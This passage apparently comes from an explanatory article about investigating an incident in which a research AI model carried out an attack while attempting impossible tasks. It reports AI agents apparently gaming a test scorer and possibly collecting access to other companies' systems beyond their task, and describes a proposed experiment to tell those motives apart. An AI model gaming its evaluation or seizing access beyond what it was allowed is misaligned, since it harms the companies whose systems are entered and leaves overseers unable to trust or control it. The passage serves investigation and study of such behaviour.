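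The investigators also couldn't run the research model that had carried out most of the attack. The Decoder reported that, shortly before the investigation began, METR had said investigators need to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Investigators could then test the simpler reading directly by giving the same agents the same impossible tasks but telling them that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents submitted their answers and stopped, the attack was probably only a way to pass the test. Passing could not be the whole explanation if they kept collecting access to other companies' systems.
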